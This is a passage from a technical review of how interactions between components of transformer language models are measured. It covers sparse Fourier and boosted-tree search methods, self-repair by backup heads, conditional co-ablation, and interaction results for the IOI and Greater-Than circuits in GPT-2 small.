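Noise is a more serious problem. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. With eight groups, the highest-order total adds and subtracts 256 outputs, so its random error is 16 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 256 outputs, so its error is one-sixteenth that of a single output. If no larger interactions are present, a pair's Fourier coefficient is up to four times smaller than its Möbius coefficient, but the noise shrinks by more.

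### SPEX and error-correcting codes

SPEX therefore looks for large Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues designed it for words and other parts of a prompt, but the procedure is the same for components.

The experimenter connects each component to a random selection of eight imaginary switches. A component is ablated if an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 possible switch settings give 256 masks, each ablating about half of the components. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, and each Fourier coefficient of the full model contributes to exactly one of them.

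If only one large coefficient contributes to a total, the experimenter can identify its members by reversing the states of different sets of components in turn, each time in all 256 masks. A reversal changes the coefficient's sign if an odd number of its members are in the reversed set. The resulting string of plus and minus signs identifies the members, much as the binary digits identified the important head.

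Noise can flip some of the signs, so SPEX takes the sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that can recover a message even if some of its digits are wrong. Finally, it repeats the process with three random wirings and peels off the terms it has found, as in the sparse Möbius transform.

The number of runs is about

C · 2^b · t · log₂(n),

with C wirings, b switches and a code designed for interactions of up to t components. The standard settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5 give about 27,500 runs for 144 components and 38,400 for 1,024. For GPT-2 small's heads, this is more than the 10,441 runs it takes to measure every pair directly. At these settings, SPEX becomes cheaper than direct measurement of pairs only above about 250 components, although it also finds interactions of higher order.

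SPEX fails if there are too many large coefficients. If 50 of them are spread randomly over 256 totals, each has an 83% chance of being alone in its total in a given wiring. With 500, the chance is 14%, so peeling can start from only a small share of them. Ten perfect backups are an extreme case because they produce 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX, a method from Butler and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it relies on hierarchy, meaning that large interactions tend to come with large effects for smaller sets of the same components. It first runs the model on random masks, with each component missing half the time, and then fits boosted decision trees to the outputs. Each tree predicts the output from a short series of questions about which components are missing, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The search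 for interactions then uses the fitted trees instead of the model, so it needs no further runs.

The trees convert exactly into Fourier coefficients. For two perfect backups, A and B, a tree could split first on whether A is missing and, if it is, then on whether B is missing, predicting one unit of damage only if both are. The conversion starts at the last split, where the average of the two predictions becomes a constant and half their difference becomes the coefficient of the component being split on.

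- The question about B has answers 0 (present) and 1 (missing). This gives a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for B.
- The question about A leads either to 0 or to the result for B. Averaging these gives a constant of ¼ and a coefficient of −¼ for B. Half their difference gives −¼ for A and +¼ for the pair.

Multiplying the pair's coefficient by (−2)² gives the correct interaction of 1. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees, keeps the largest ones, and can refit their values to the original runs.

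On movie reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed 7 to 13 times fewer runs than SPEX to predict the output equally well. Butler and colleagues set the number of masks at αn log₂(n), where n is the number of components and α is between 2 and 8. With 96 heads and α = 8, this gives about 5,000 masks, which they used in their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. At 1.7 seconds per mask, the runs took about two and a half hours on a single processor.

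Trees are poor at finding interactions without lower-order effects. Each question in a tree is chosen by how much it improves the predictions, so if no single component predicts anything on its own, no first question improves them. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made of ten interactions, each among five inputs, with no lower-order effects.

### Screening pairs with second derivatives

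An experimenter with access to the model's internals can also use derivatives. One backward pass through the network gives a gradient, which estimates every component's main effect. A Hessian-vector product measures how this gradient changes when the activations move in a chosen direction. If that direction is towards ablating head A, the result estimates A's interactions with every other head at once, so 144 products, one per head, would cover all the pairs in GPT-2 small. If few pairs interact, directions that combine several heads can reduce the number of products needed.

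*When Attribution Patching Lies* uses the same tool to check gradient estimates for single components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines a reliability score,

|δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|),

where δ is the change in the component's activation, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and Δ̂ is the gradient's estimate. The score compares the second-order correction with the first-order estimate, and a high value flags a component that needs the correction. But the correction depends only on the component's own curvature. The local interaction between A and B comes from the cross term, δ_AᵀHδ_B, which can be large even if neither component has any curvature of its own.

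These estimates describe small changes, so they can miss interactions that appear only under full ablation. They also miss cases where three components back each other up. Suppose the damage from ablating components A, B and C is abc, where a, b and c run from 0 (intact) to 1 (ablated). Every second derivative is then zero at the intact model. Taking the derivatives with C half ablated would give an interaction of 0.5 between A and B.

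### A test with known answers

The correct terms in Erramilli's artificial system of 64 components are known, so we can count how many measurements the search needs to find them. Four of the 2,080 possible main effects and pair interactions are nonzero: two main effects, one interaction between components with no main effects, and one interaction that imitates redundancy.

Erramilli counted a search as successful if it found at least 99% of the true pairs on average and reached a held-out R² of at least 0.95. Matching pursuit with pair columns first met both conditions with 64 masks for the smaller of two intervention sizes and 72 for the larger. Testing every pair would take 2,016 probes. The formula K log(N/K) gives 25, so the constant it omits was nearly 3 here.

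Hessian-vector products met the same conditions with 12 and 24 queries, plus one backward pass for the main effects. Each query returns 64 numbers instead of one, which helps explain why so few were enough. Without the main effects, the products still identified the right pairs, but the predictions' R² was only 0.36 for the smaller interventions and 0.60 for the larger ones.

Both results come from favourable conditions. There were few true terms, and the candidate list included all of them. The response was also exactly quadratic, unlike a transformer's, so the local second derivatives gave the full interactions after a known rescaling.

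Erramilli then added random noise to the measurements from 96 masks. For the smaller interventions, the search still found the right pairs at five times the noise level at which its predictions remained accurate, and for the larger ones, at four times. An experimenter can therefore use a noisy search to shortlist pairs and then measure them directly. Measuring 50 pairs takes at most 151 more runs: one of the intact model, up to 100 single ablations and 50 double ablations.

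### Main effects as a guide to interactions

Many searches save runs by looking for interactions only among components that have main effects. Whether this works depends on the state of the other components when the main effects are measured. The table compares main effects in the intact model with average effects when each of the other components is missing half the time.

| Arrangement | Each main effect, intact | Each average effect, half missing | Interaction |
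|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect backups | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chain of two | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Two components that cancel each other | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A search that starts from single ablations of the intact model would never test the backups. With half-density masks, the search would detect an effect for each backup and could find the pair. The third row shows the opposite problem. Removing either component alone does one unit of damage, but removing both does none, so at half density each component's effect averages to zero. ProxySPEX could therefore miss this pair, even though single ablations reveal both components.

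Half-density masks also help less with larger groups of backups. With ten perfect backups, each one's average effect is only 0.002, because the other nine are all missing in one mask out of 512.

Butler and colleagues' evidence for hierarchy is about words and image patches. Heads with backups may follow a different pattern, particularly if the backups come in large groups.

### Whether half-density masks test the right model

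Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would probably leave too little of the model to study. Bair and colleagues warn that removing too many heads can damage a model so much that individual heads' contributions disappear, and their chosen settings for this model remove only about 10 to 50 at a time. But masks that remove so few heads rarely remove both members of a pair. If each mask removes 2% of the heads, it takes about 25,000 runs to see a given pair removed together ten times, compared with 40 runs if each mask removes half.

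Butler and colleagues avoid this problem by searching three layers at a time. Each mask removes about 48 heads, half of those in the group but only 5% of those in the model. But the search cannot find interactions between different groups of layers. Searching the whole model this way would cover only about 9% of its pairs of heads.

They also scale up the remaining heads in a layer. If half the heads are missing, they double the combined output of the rest. This keeps the output near its normal size, but it can create interactions within the layer, because removing one head changes how much the others are scaled up. Ablating the same heads later without rescaling may therefore give a different interaction.

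The choice of masks also affects which interactions seem important. On the IOI task, the interaction between the Name Movers and their backups is large when both groups are fully removed. But when Erramilli tested predictions on 239 different masks, adding a term for this interaction reduced the average error only from 0.386 to 0.377, while a term for the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers reduced it to 0.259. Few masks came close to removing every Name Mover and every backup, so the interaction between those two groups rarely had its full effect. A search that ranks interactions by how much they improve predictions on random masks could therefore rank it low.

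Measuring a shortlisted pair in the intact model shows whether the two components interact there, but a result of zero does not prove the search was wrong. For example, if three components are perfect backups for one another, any two of them interact only once the third is ablated.

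## Which components matter only after others have been removed?

A backup component can look useless in the intact model because the main component it backs up is still working. To find the backup, an experimenter has to remove the main component first and then see which others have become important. Backups are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a removed one within the same run.

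### The Hydra effect

A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to a token's logit, ignoring any response from later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. It should have lowered the logit by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before.

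Late MLP layers compensated differently, by lowering the leading token's score less than they normally do. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model self-repaired even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

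Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs when single heads are ablated, on ordinary text and in several model families. They measure it as the direct effect lost minus the actual drop in the correct token's logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair is usually incomplete, but it varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the direct effect lost.

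### Rescaling, erasure and backup

Layer normalization causes part of the repair. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies what the other components wrote. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a typical head's direct effect.

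A second mechanism involves components that partly erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose head P adds x to a logit and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing P also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair, though the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

Attention heads can do the same. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) show that Negative Name Mover 10.7 mainly lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text. When the Name Movers are removed, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers the score less. The two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the self-repair among later heads on the IOI task.

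True backups instead take over the removed component's work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. As evidence, they found that the Backup Name Movers copy names on some ordinary text, and also start to do so on the IOI task if they receive the version of the stream that the Name Movers read. Previous Token and Induction heads, however, do not seem to have backups of this kind.

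Backups and erasers can both have positive interactions with the component they respond to, so the sign of the interaction is not enough to distinguish them. Removing that component increases a backup's effect but eliminates an eraser's. To find backups, researchers therefore need to check whether a component's effect grows when another is removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues, writing in July 2026, turn this check into a procedure called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter chooses a primary set S, such as the three Name Movers, and then takes the following steps:

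1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Calculate the size of each candidate's effect in steps 2 and 4, and rank the candidates by how much it grew.

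The size of a logit change is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², summed over every token i and averaged over prompts,

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the change. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't count, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The eraser N gets a negative score, because its effect shrinks when P is removed.

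The change in a candidate's effect is a sum of interactions. After S is removed, ablating u does additional damage of Δ(S and u) − Δ(S). By the Möbius formula, Δ(S and u) is the sum of the terms for all nonempty subsets of S and u together, and Δ(S) is the sum for all nonempty subsets of S alone. Every term without u occurs in both sums and cancels. The remaining terms are

Δ(S and u) − Δ(S) = Σ I(R and u), summed over every subset R of S.

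When R is empty, the term is Δ(u), the candidate's effect in the intact model. Subtracting it from both sides gives

[Δ(S and u) − Δ(S)] − Δ(u) = Σ I(R and u), summed over every nonempty subset R of S.

The left side is the change in the candidate's effect, and the right side includes every interaction of any order between the candidate and members of S. In the invented example, A's effect is 0.2 in the intact model and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 with B and C removed. The change of 0.5 equals I(AB) + I(AC) + I(ABC) = 0.7 + 0 − 0.2.

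The procedure needs one run of the intact model, one with S ablated and two for each candidate. With the three Name Movers as S and the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small as candidates, that is 284 runs. Each candidate has seven interactions with the Name Movers, and measuring all of them separately would take 1,136 runs. With ten heads in S and 134 candidates, the procedure would need 270 runs, while measuring the interactions separately would take 138,240.

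### What the sum and the score leave out

The drawback of this saving is that a sum does not show which interactions produced it. A change of 0.5 could come from one pair or from a single interaction among u and all of S. Interactions with opposite signs can also cancel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of +0.050 between backup head 10.10 and Name Mover 9.9, but −0.015 between 10.10 and all three Name Movers removed together. The other six interactions in this sum must therefore add up to −0.065. Repeating the procedure with smaller primary sets would show which interactions contribute.

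Because the score compares squared effects, it can also miss an effect that changes sign. On the IOI task, backup head 11.2 harms performance in the intact model (−0.359) but helps once the Name Movers are removed (+0.237). This interaction of +0.596 is the largest change among the backups, yet the square of the average effect falls from 0.129 to 0.056. If the score used only this average logit difference, it would be negative for head 11.2.

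Backups that can replace each other are even harder to detect. If P has two perfect backups, ablating either one after P is removed has no effect because the other remains, so both score zero. Conditional co-ablation therefore misses redundancy among the backups, just as ablating one component at a time misses it in the full network.

### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are indistinguishable from irrelevant components in the intact model. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is removed. Let b and n be the activations of two other components, both equal to 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Suppose the output is

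q + (1 − q)b.

While q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect and the derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of n, because it isn't in the formula. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, derivative and single-ablation effect therefore gives b and n the same value. Once q = 0, ablating b reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

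The proof does not cover every possible measurement of the intact model. The second derivative with respect to q and b is −1, so a test for pairwise interactions would detect this backup. A researcher might also identify it by checking which other components are active at the same time, or what a head attends to.

### The IOI test

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method, given the three Name Movers as the primary set, ranked the eight Backup Name Movers highly among the other 141 heads. They zero-ablated the heads on 96 prompts from one template and repeated the test with four samples of prompts. They scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head outside the eight. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

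| How the score estimates a head's effect | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The gradient row uses the best of three gradient methods on the intact model. Comparing the two states matters much more than the choice between gradients and ablation. Summing only the pairwise interactions with each Name Mover gives 0.927, so higher-order interactions add little to the ranking here. Even in the ranking that scores 0.941, only four of the eight backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top 20.

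The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in damage, size of output change and depth. Removing these wrong sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, so general damage to the model is not enough to reveal the backups. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

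Rescaling does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held every layer normalization's divisor at its value in the intact model, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

Some scores from the intact model do much better than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the Name Movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. Only the second requires knowing what a Name Mover does. The comparison with 0.665 therefore shows an advantage over scores that treat each head separately, not over all scores from the intact model.

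The labels could also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups after removing the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only attention, copying behaviour and direct effects in the intact model. It contains five heads, three of which were already known as backups. On this list, conditional co-ablation had a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head alone.

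### Whether the selected heads do the repair

Removing the Name Movers eliminates 2.52 of direct support for the right name, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. The direct contribution of the eight backups rises by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16. The known backups therefore provide only about half of the compensation from heads. Some of the rest presumably comes from the Negative Name Movers, which have less to suppress.

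Gong and colleagues tested whether these changes matter by removing the Name Movers while holding other heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and holding the method's top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90. Holding random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the effect varied a lot (standard deviation 0.37).

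Another test measures whether adding the selected heads makes a circuit respond more like the full model when the Name Movers are removed. The experimenter mean-ablates every head outside the circuit, removes the Name Movers and measures the fall in logit difference. Incompleteness is the gap between this fall and the fall in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the known backups and 0.24 with the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Incompleteness was lower still, at 0.18, when heads were chosen for the largest effects after removal, without subtracting their original effects, so this test alone does not favour conditional co-ablation.

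Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads could stand in for the known backups by removing each group along with the Name Movers. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on an average prompt, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The selected heads match the backups better than random heads do, but the match is far from exact.

Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across 12 combinations of primary set and prompt type in GPT-2 small, the score was positively correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In all eight, removing four Induction heads together with the method's ten top-ranked heads did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. In five, it also did more damage than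 removing the four with the next ten Induction heads. But removing heads that are important in the intact model would also add damage, so this test does not show that the selected heads are backups.

### Backups that barely interact with the Name Movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup's effect on the logit difference changes when the Name Movers are removed. This change is the sum of all interactions between the backup and the Name Movers, by the identity above. The descriptions come from Wang and colleagues.

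| Head | Behaviour | Effect, Name Movers present | Effect, Name Movers removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a Name Mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a Name Mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a Name Mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a Name Mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
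| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes negatively | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends mostly to the first "John" and favours it | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

Three of the four backups that behave most like Name Movers have almost no interaction with the Name Movers. Most of the total interaction of 1.06 comes from heads 11.2 and 10.2, which do not behave like Name Movers. This seems hard to reconcile with a method that identifies backups by their response to removing the Name Movers and reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.941.

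Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so removing the Name Movers cannot change the outputs of these two backups. Their effects can change only if later components respond to them differently. Wang and colleagues counted heads as backups if their direct effect was above a threshold after the removal, whether or not it had grown. Their list of backups can therefore include heads that never take over any of the Name Movers' work.

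The type of ablation probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation, replacing outputs with those from prompts with unrelated names, while Gong and colleagues mainly used zero ablation. But Gong and colleagues' ROC-AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 across the four kinds of replacement they tried. In their zero-ablation data, the average backup head's effect on the logit difference grew by 0.056, less than the 0.132 implied by the table. Resample ablation therefore did not make the interactions smaller overall, although it could have done so for particular heads.

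The output measure matters more. Conditional co-ablation measures changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect, by squared size, is in the difference between the two names. A head that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, so it could have an interaction near zero in the table and still rank highly in Gong and colleagues' test.

Grouping the backups also hides some of the difference between heads. In the zero-ablation data, removing the Name Movers causes 0.28 damage, removing the eight backups causes 0.30, and removing both groups causes 1.30, an interaction of 0.72. The interactions of individual backups with the Name Movers add up to only about 0.45. The other 0.27 must come from interactions that involve at least two backups, as expected if the backups partly compensate for each other. A backup can therefore contribute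 to the group's interaction even if its individual interaction with the Name Movers is small.

The two sets of results are compatible because the ROC-AUC depends on the average rank of the eight labelled heads, so it can be high even if some of them barely respond to the removal. Measuring heads 10.10 and 10.1 with both outputs, on the same prompts and with the same replacements, would show whether they respond in ways the logit difference doesn't capture. Removing the other backups as well would show whether those backups were compensating for these two heads.

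## What have these measurements found in language models?

The most detailed results come from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew what many of the heads do. In larger models, they have mostly measured how much interactions matter overall, without explaining individual ones.

### Name Movers and Negative Name Movers

Erramilli measured interactions among three groups of IOI heads: the three Name Movers, their eight backups and the two Negative Name Movers. Erramilli ablated 21 combinations of these heads on 128 pairs of names, with four sentence frames and both name orders. The table shows the average interactions in logit difference.

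| Groups | Pairs of heads | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 6 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 0.305 |
| Name Movers and backups | 24 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.045 |
| Backups and Negative Name Movers | 16 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.031 |

The interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers is larger than the well-known one between Name Movers and their backups. The difference is 0.75 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.93) with mean ablation and 0.41 (0.21 to 0.61) with zero ablation. The last column averages each total over the pairs of heads, so it does not describe any particular pair.

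The damage from removing each group shows where the largest interaction comes from. These figures are for mean ablation, and a negative value means the logit difference improved.

| | Negative Name Movers in place | Negative Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers in place | 0 | −2.270 |
| Name Movers removed | 0.304 | −0.136 |

Removing the Negative Name Movers improves the logit difference by 2.27 when the Name Movers are intact, but by only 0.44 when the Name Movers have also been removed. Erramilli attributes this to the copy suppression described earlier, since there is less to suppress when the Name Movers no longer promote "Mary".

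The same table helps explain why the Name Movers seem unimportant when researchers remove them alone. Removing them causes a drop of only 0.304 when the Negative Name Movers are in place, but a drop of 2.134, seven times as large, when the Negative Name Movers are also removed. Normally, the Negative Name Movers offset most of the lost support for "Mary" by suppressing it less. This is self-repair, although no other head takes over the Name Movers' work.

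Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern with resample ablation. Removing head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.27 when the Name Movers are missing. The interaction between this head and the Name Movers is therefore about 1.52.

The interaction depends less on the type of ablation than the main effect does. Erramilli's figures for zero ablation imply that removing the Name Movers alone increases the logit difference by about 0.12, whereas removing them with mean ablation reduces it by 0.304. The interaction between the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers changes only from 1.83 to 1.68.

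Pair interactions do not account for all the damage from removing the three groups together. The third-order interaction is 0.319 with mean ablation (95% interval 0.215 to 0.439) and 0.601 with zero ablation (0.417 to 0.790). With mean ablation, removing the Negative Name Movers therefore raises the interaction between the Name Movers and their backups from 1.08 to about 1.40, likely because the Negative Name Movers can no longer offset part of the loss by suppressing less.

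### Predicting new combinations

Large interactions between whole groups may matter little when only some of the heads are ablated. Erramilli therefore also measured 239 sets of ablated heads, using mean ablation and 256 pairs of names in one template. The simplest model added up the three groups' effects, where each effect could depend in any way on the number of heads ablated in that group. Each interaction term in the other models was the product of the shares of heads ablated in two groups. The table shows how well the models predicted sets held out of the fitting.

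| Model | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With Name Movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With Name Movers × Negative Name Movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| With backups × Negative Name Movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With all three interactions | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Adding the interaction term for Name Movers and Negative Name Movers explains more than half of the variance that the simplest model leaves unexplained. Giving each head its own effect, without interactions, raises R² only to 0.759. Treating all heads in a group alike is therefore not the reason the simplest model fits poorly.

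The best single term reduces average error by 0.127, with a 95% interval of 0.120 to 0.134. It helped in all 200 of Erramilli's splits of the masks into fitting and test sets, while the term for backups and Negative Name Movers helped in only 154. These intervals account for variation in the choice of names but not in the choice of template or masks. Erramilli deliberately included many masks that removed at least two Name Movers, so the additive model might do better on ordinary random masks.

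### Chains that help and chains that harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used resample ablation on 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure 36 interactions between an S-Inhibition head and a head upstream of it. All 36 were negative, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

The strongest interaction was −0.503, between Induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6. The damage from removing head 5.5 is 1.082 in the intact model but only 0.579 once head 8.6 has been removed, so almost half of head 5.5's effect depends on head 8.6.

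Adding up each upstream head's interactions with all four S-Inhibition heads gives a more complete test of the chain. The last column below is the sum of the two before it and gives the predicted damage from removing the upstream head when all four S-Inhibition heads have already been removed, assuming higher-order interactions are negligible.

| Upstream head | Damage when removed alone | Sum of four interactions | Predicted damage without S-Inhibition |
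|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, Induction | 1.082 | −1.013 | 0.069 |
| 3.0, Duplicate Token | 0.544 | −0.446 | 0.098 |
| 4.11, Previous Token | 0.451 | −0.495 | −0.044 |
| 6.9, Induction | 0.443 | −0.520 | −0.077 |
| 5.9, Induction | 0.380 | −0.402 | −0.022 |
| 0.1, Duplicate Token | 0.181 | −0.147 | 0.034 |
| 0.10, Duplicate Token | 0.172 | −0.181 | −0.009 |
| 5.8, Induction | 0.106 | −0.223 | −0.117 |
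| 2.2, Previous Token | 0.059 | −0.060 | −0.001 |

For most heads, the interactions almost exactly cancel the main effect. Wang and colleagues' account predicts this, because these heads should influence the answer mainly through the S-Inhibition heads. Head 5.8 fits less well because its interactions add up to twice its main effect. Removing all four S-Inhibition heads together would show whether higher-order terms offset the excess.

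The Negative Name Movers also depend on the S-Inhibition heads, but those eight interactions are all positive, from 0.112 to 0.630. Removing head 8.6 halves the harm each Negative Name Mover does. The sign differs because these chains end in a head that lowers the logit difference. Suppose two components form a perfect chain that lowers the logit difference by one unit. Removing either or both then does −1 unit of damage, so the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. A harmful chain therefore has the same interaction sign as a pair of helpful components that back each other up.

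### A map of ten heads

Those measurements cover each pair only when the rest of the model is intact. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues ablated every subset of ten IOI heads, which shows how interactions change when other heads are missing. For each pair, they report the most negative interaction (synergy) and the most positive (redundancy) across the 256 states of the other eight heads. The table below shows average sizes in logit difference.

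| Heads | Pairs | Synergy (most negative) | Redundancy (most positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and Previous Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and Duplicate Token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The pairs in the first three rows almost never behave like backups, whichever of the other eight heads are missing, which strengthens the evidence that they form chains. Induction head 5.5 and Duplicate Token head 3.0 show the opposite pattern and never behave like a chain. This fits their roles, since both signal that a name has occurred before but detect the repetition in different ways.

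The last two rows are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would mostly be redundant and report that the prediction held, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads. Each score is also the most extreme value among 256 states, so it is a poor guide to how a pair usually behaves.

Each single-head score from Aghilar and colleagues is the gain from restoring that head while the other nine stay ablated, which they equate with ordinary single-head patching. The low scores of Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0 (−0.05 and −0.24) show that these heads achieve little without the other nine, but removing either head from the intact model could still do considerable damage.

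A larger run covered 26 heads, three of which (5.6, 11.3 and 11.6) are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Redundancy exceeded synergy by an average of 0.877 for pairs of a Negative Name Mover and an S-Inhibition head, which agrees with the eight positive interactions above. Average synergy between S-Inhibition heads fell from 0.200 to 0.148, but adding heads creates more states to search, so it should never lower the largest value. The run probably missed some of the strongest interactions because it could test only a sample of the 67 million combinations. Different prompts could also explain the fall.

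### Testing a circuit against the rest of the model

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating it and measuring how much performance falls, or by ablating everything else and measuring how much performance remains. If effects were additive, both tests would give the same estimate of the circuit's contribution.

They disagree sharply for the IOI circuit. In the results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues given earlier, the damage was 4.75 (±0.14) for the circuit's heads, 1.44 (±0.08) for the other heads and 3.68 (±0.15) for all of them. The first test therefore gives the circuit a contribution of 4.75. For the second, compare the model that has only the circuit's heads with the model that has no heads:

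3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24.

The interaction between the circuit and the other heads has size 2.52, which is the difference between 4.75 and 2.24 apart from rounding. The circuit accounts for 129% of the damage from ablating every head by the first test and 61% by the second. Both percentages are correct, but they differ because the other heads are working in the first test and not in the second.

A common measure of a circuit's faithfulness is the gap between the full model's performance and the circuit's, which is 1.44 here. But when the circuit is removed, also removing the heads outside it improves the logit difference by 1.08, so a faithfulness score does not show whether those heads help in general.

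Removing only the circuit also hurts performance more than removing every head. If these prompts have the average lead of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found, removing every head leaves the two names almost level, while removing only the circuit leaves the wrong name ahead by about 1.2. One possible reason is that the resampled circuit heads carry information about unrelated names while the other heads still respond to "Mary" and "John". When all the heads' outputs come from the corrupted prompt, they are consistent with one another.

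Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024, when removing all the connections between components had less impact than removing only those in the IOI circuit.

### MLP layers in the Greater-Than task

Interactions among the first four MLP layers in the Greater-Than task show that MLP layers can also combine chains and redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these interactions on 1,000 prompts, replacing the outputs of ablated layers with their averages over prompts whose first year ended in 01. Their output measure was the average logit of the valid year endings minus the average logit of the invalid ones.

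Hanna and colleagues, who mapped this circuit in 2023, described the layers as a chain in which each layer relies on the earlier ones, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1. This structure alone would produce no positive interactions, but layer 2 has positive interactions with layer 1 (0.216 ± 0.013) and layer 3 (0.134 ± 0.013). The interactions between layer 0 and each of the next three layers are negative, as is the interaction between layers 1 and 3.

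The measured damage is 0.374 from removing layer 1 alone and 0.517 from removing layer 2 alone, which add up to 0.891. Removing both layers together does 1.107 of damage, 24% more than that sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that layer 2 partly compensates for the loss of layer 1 or layer 3.

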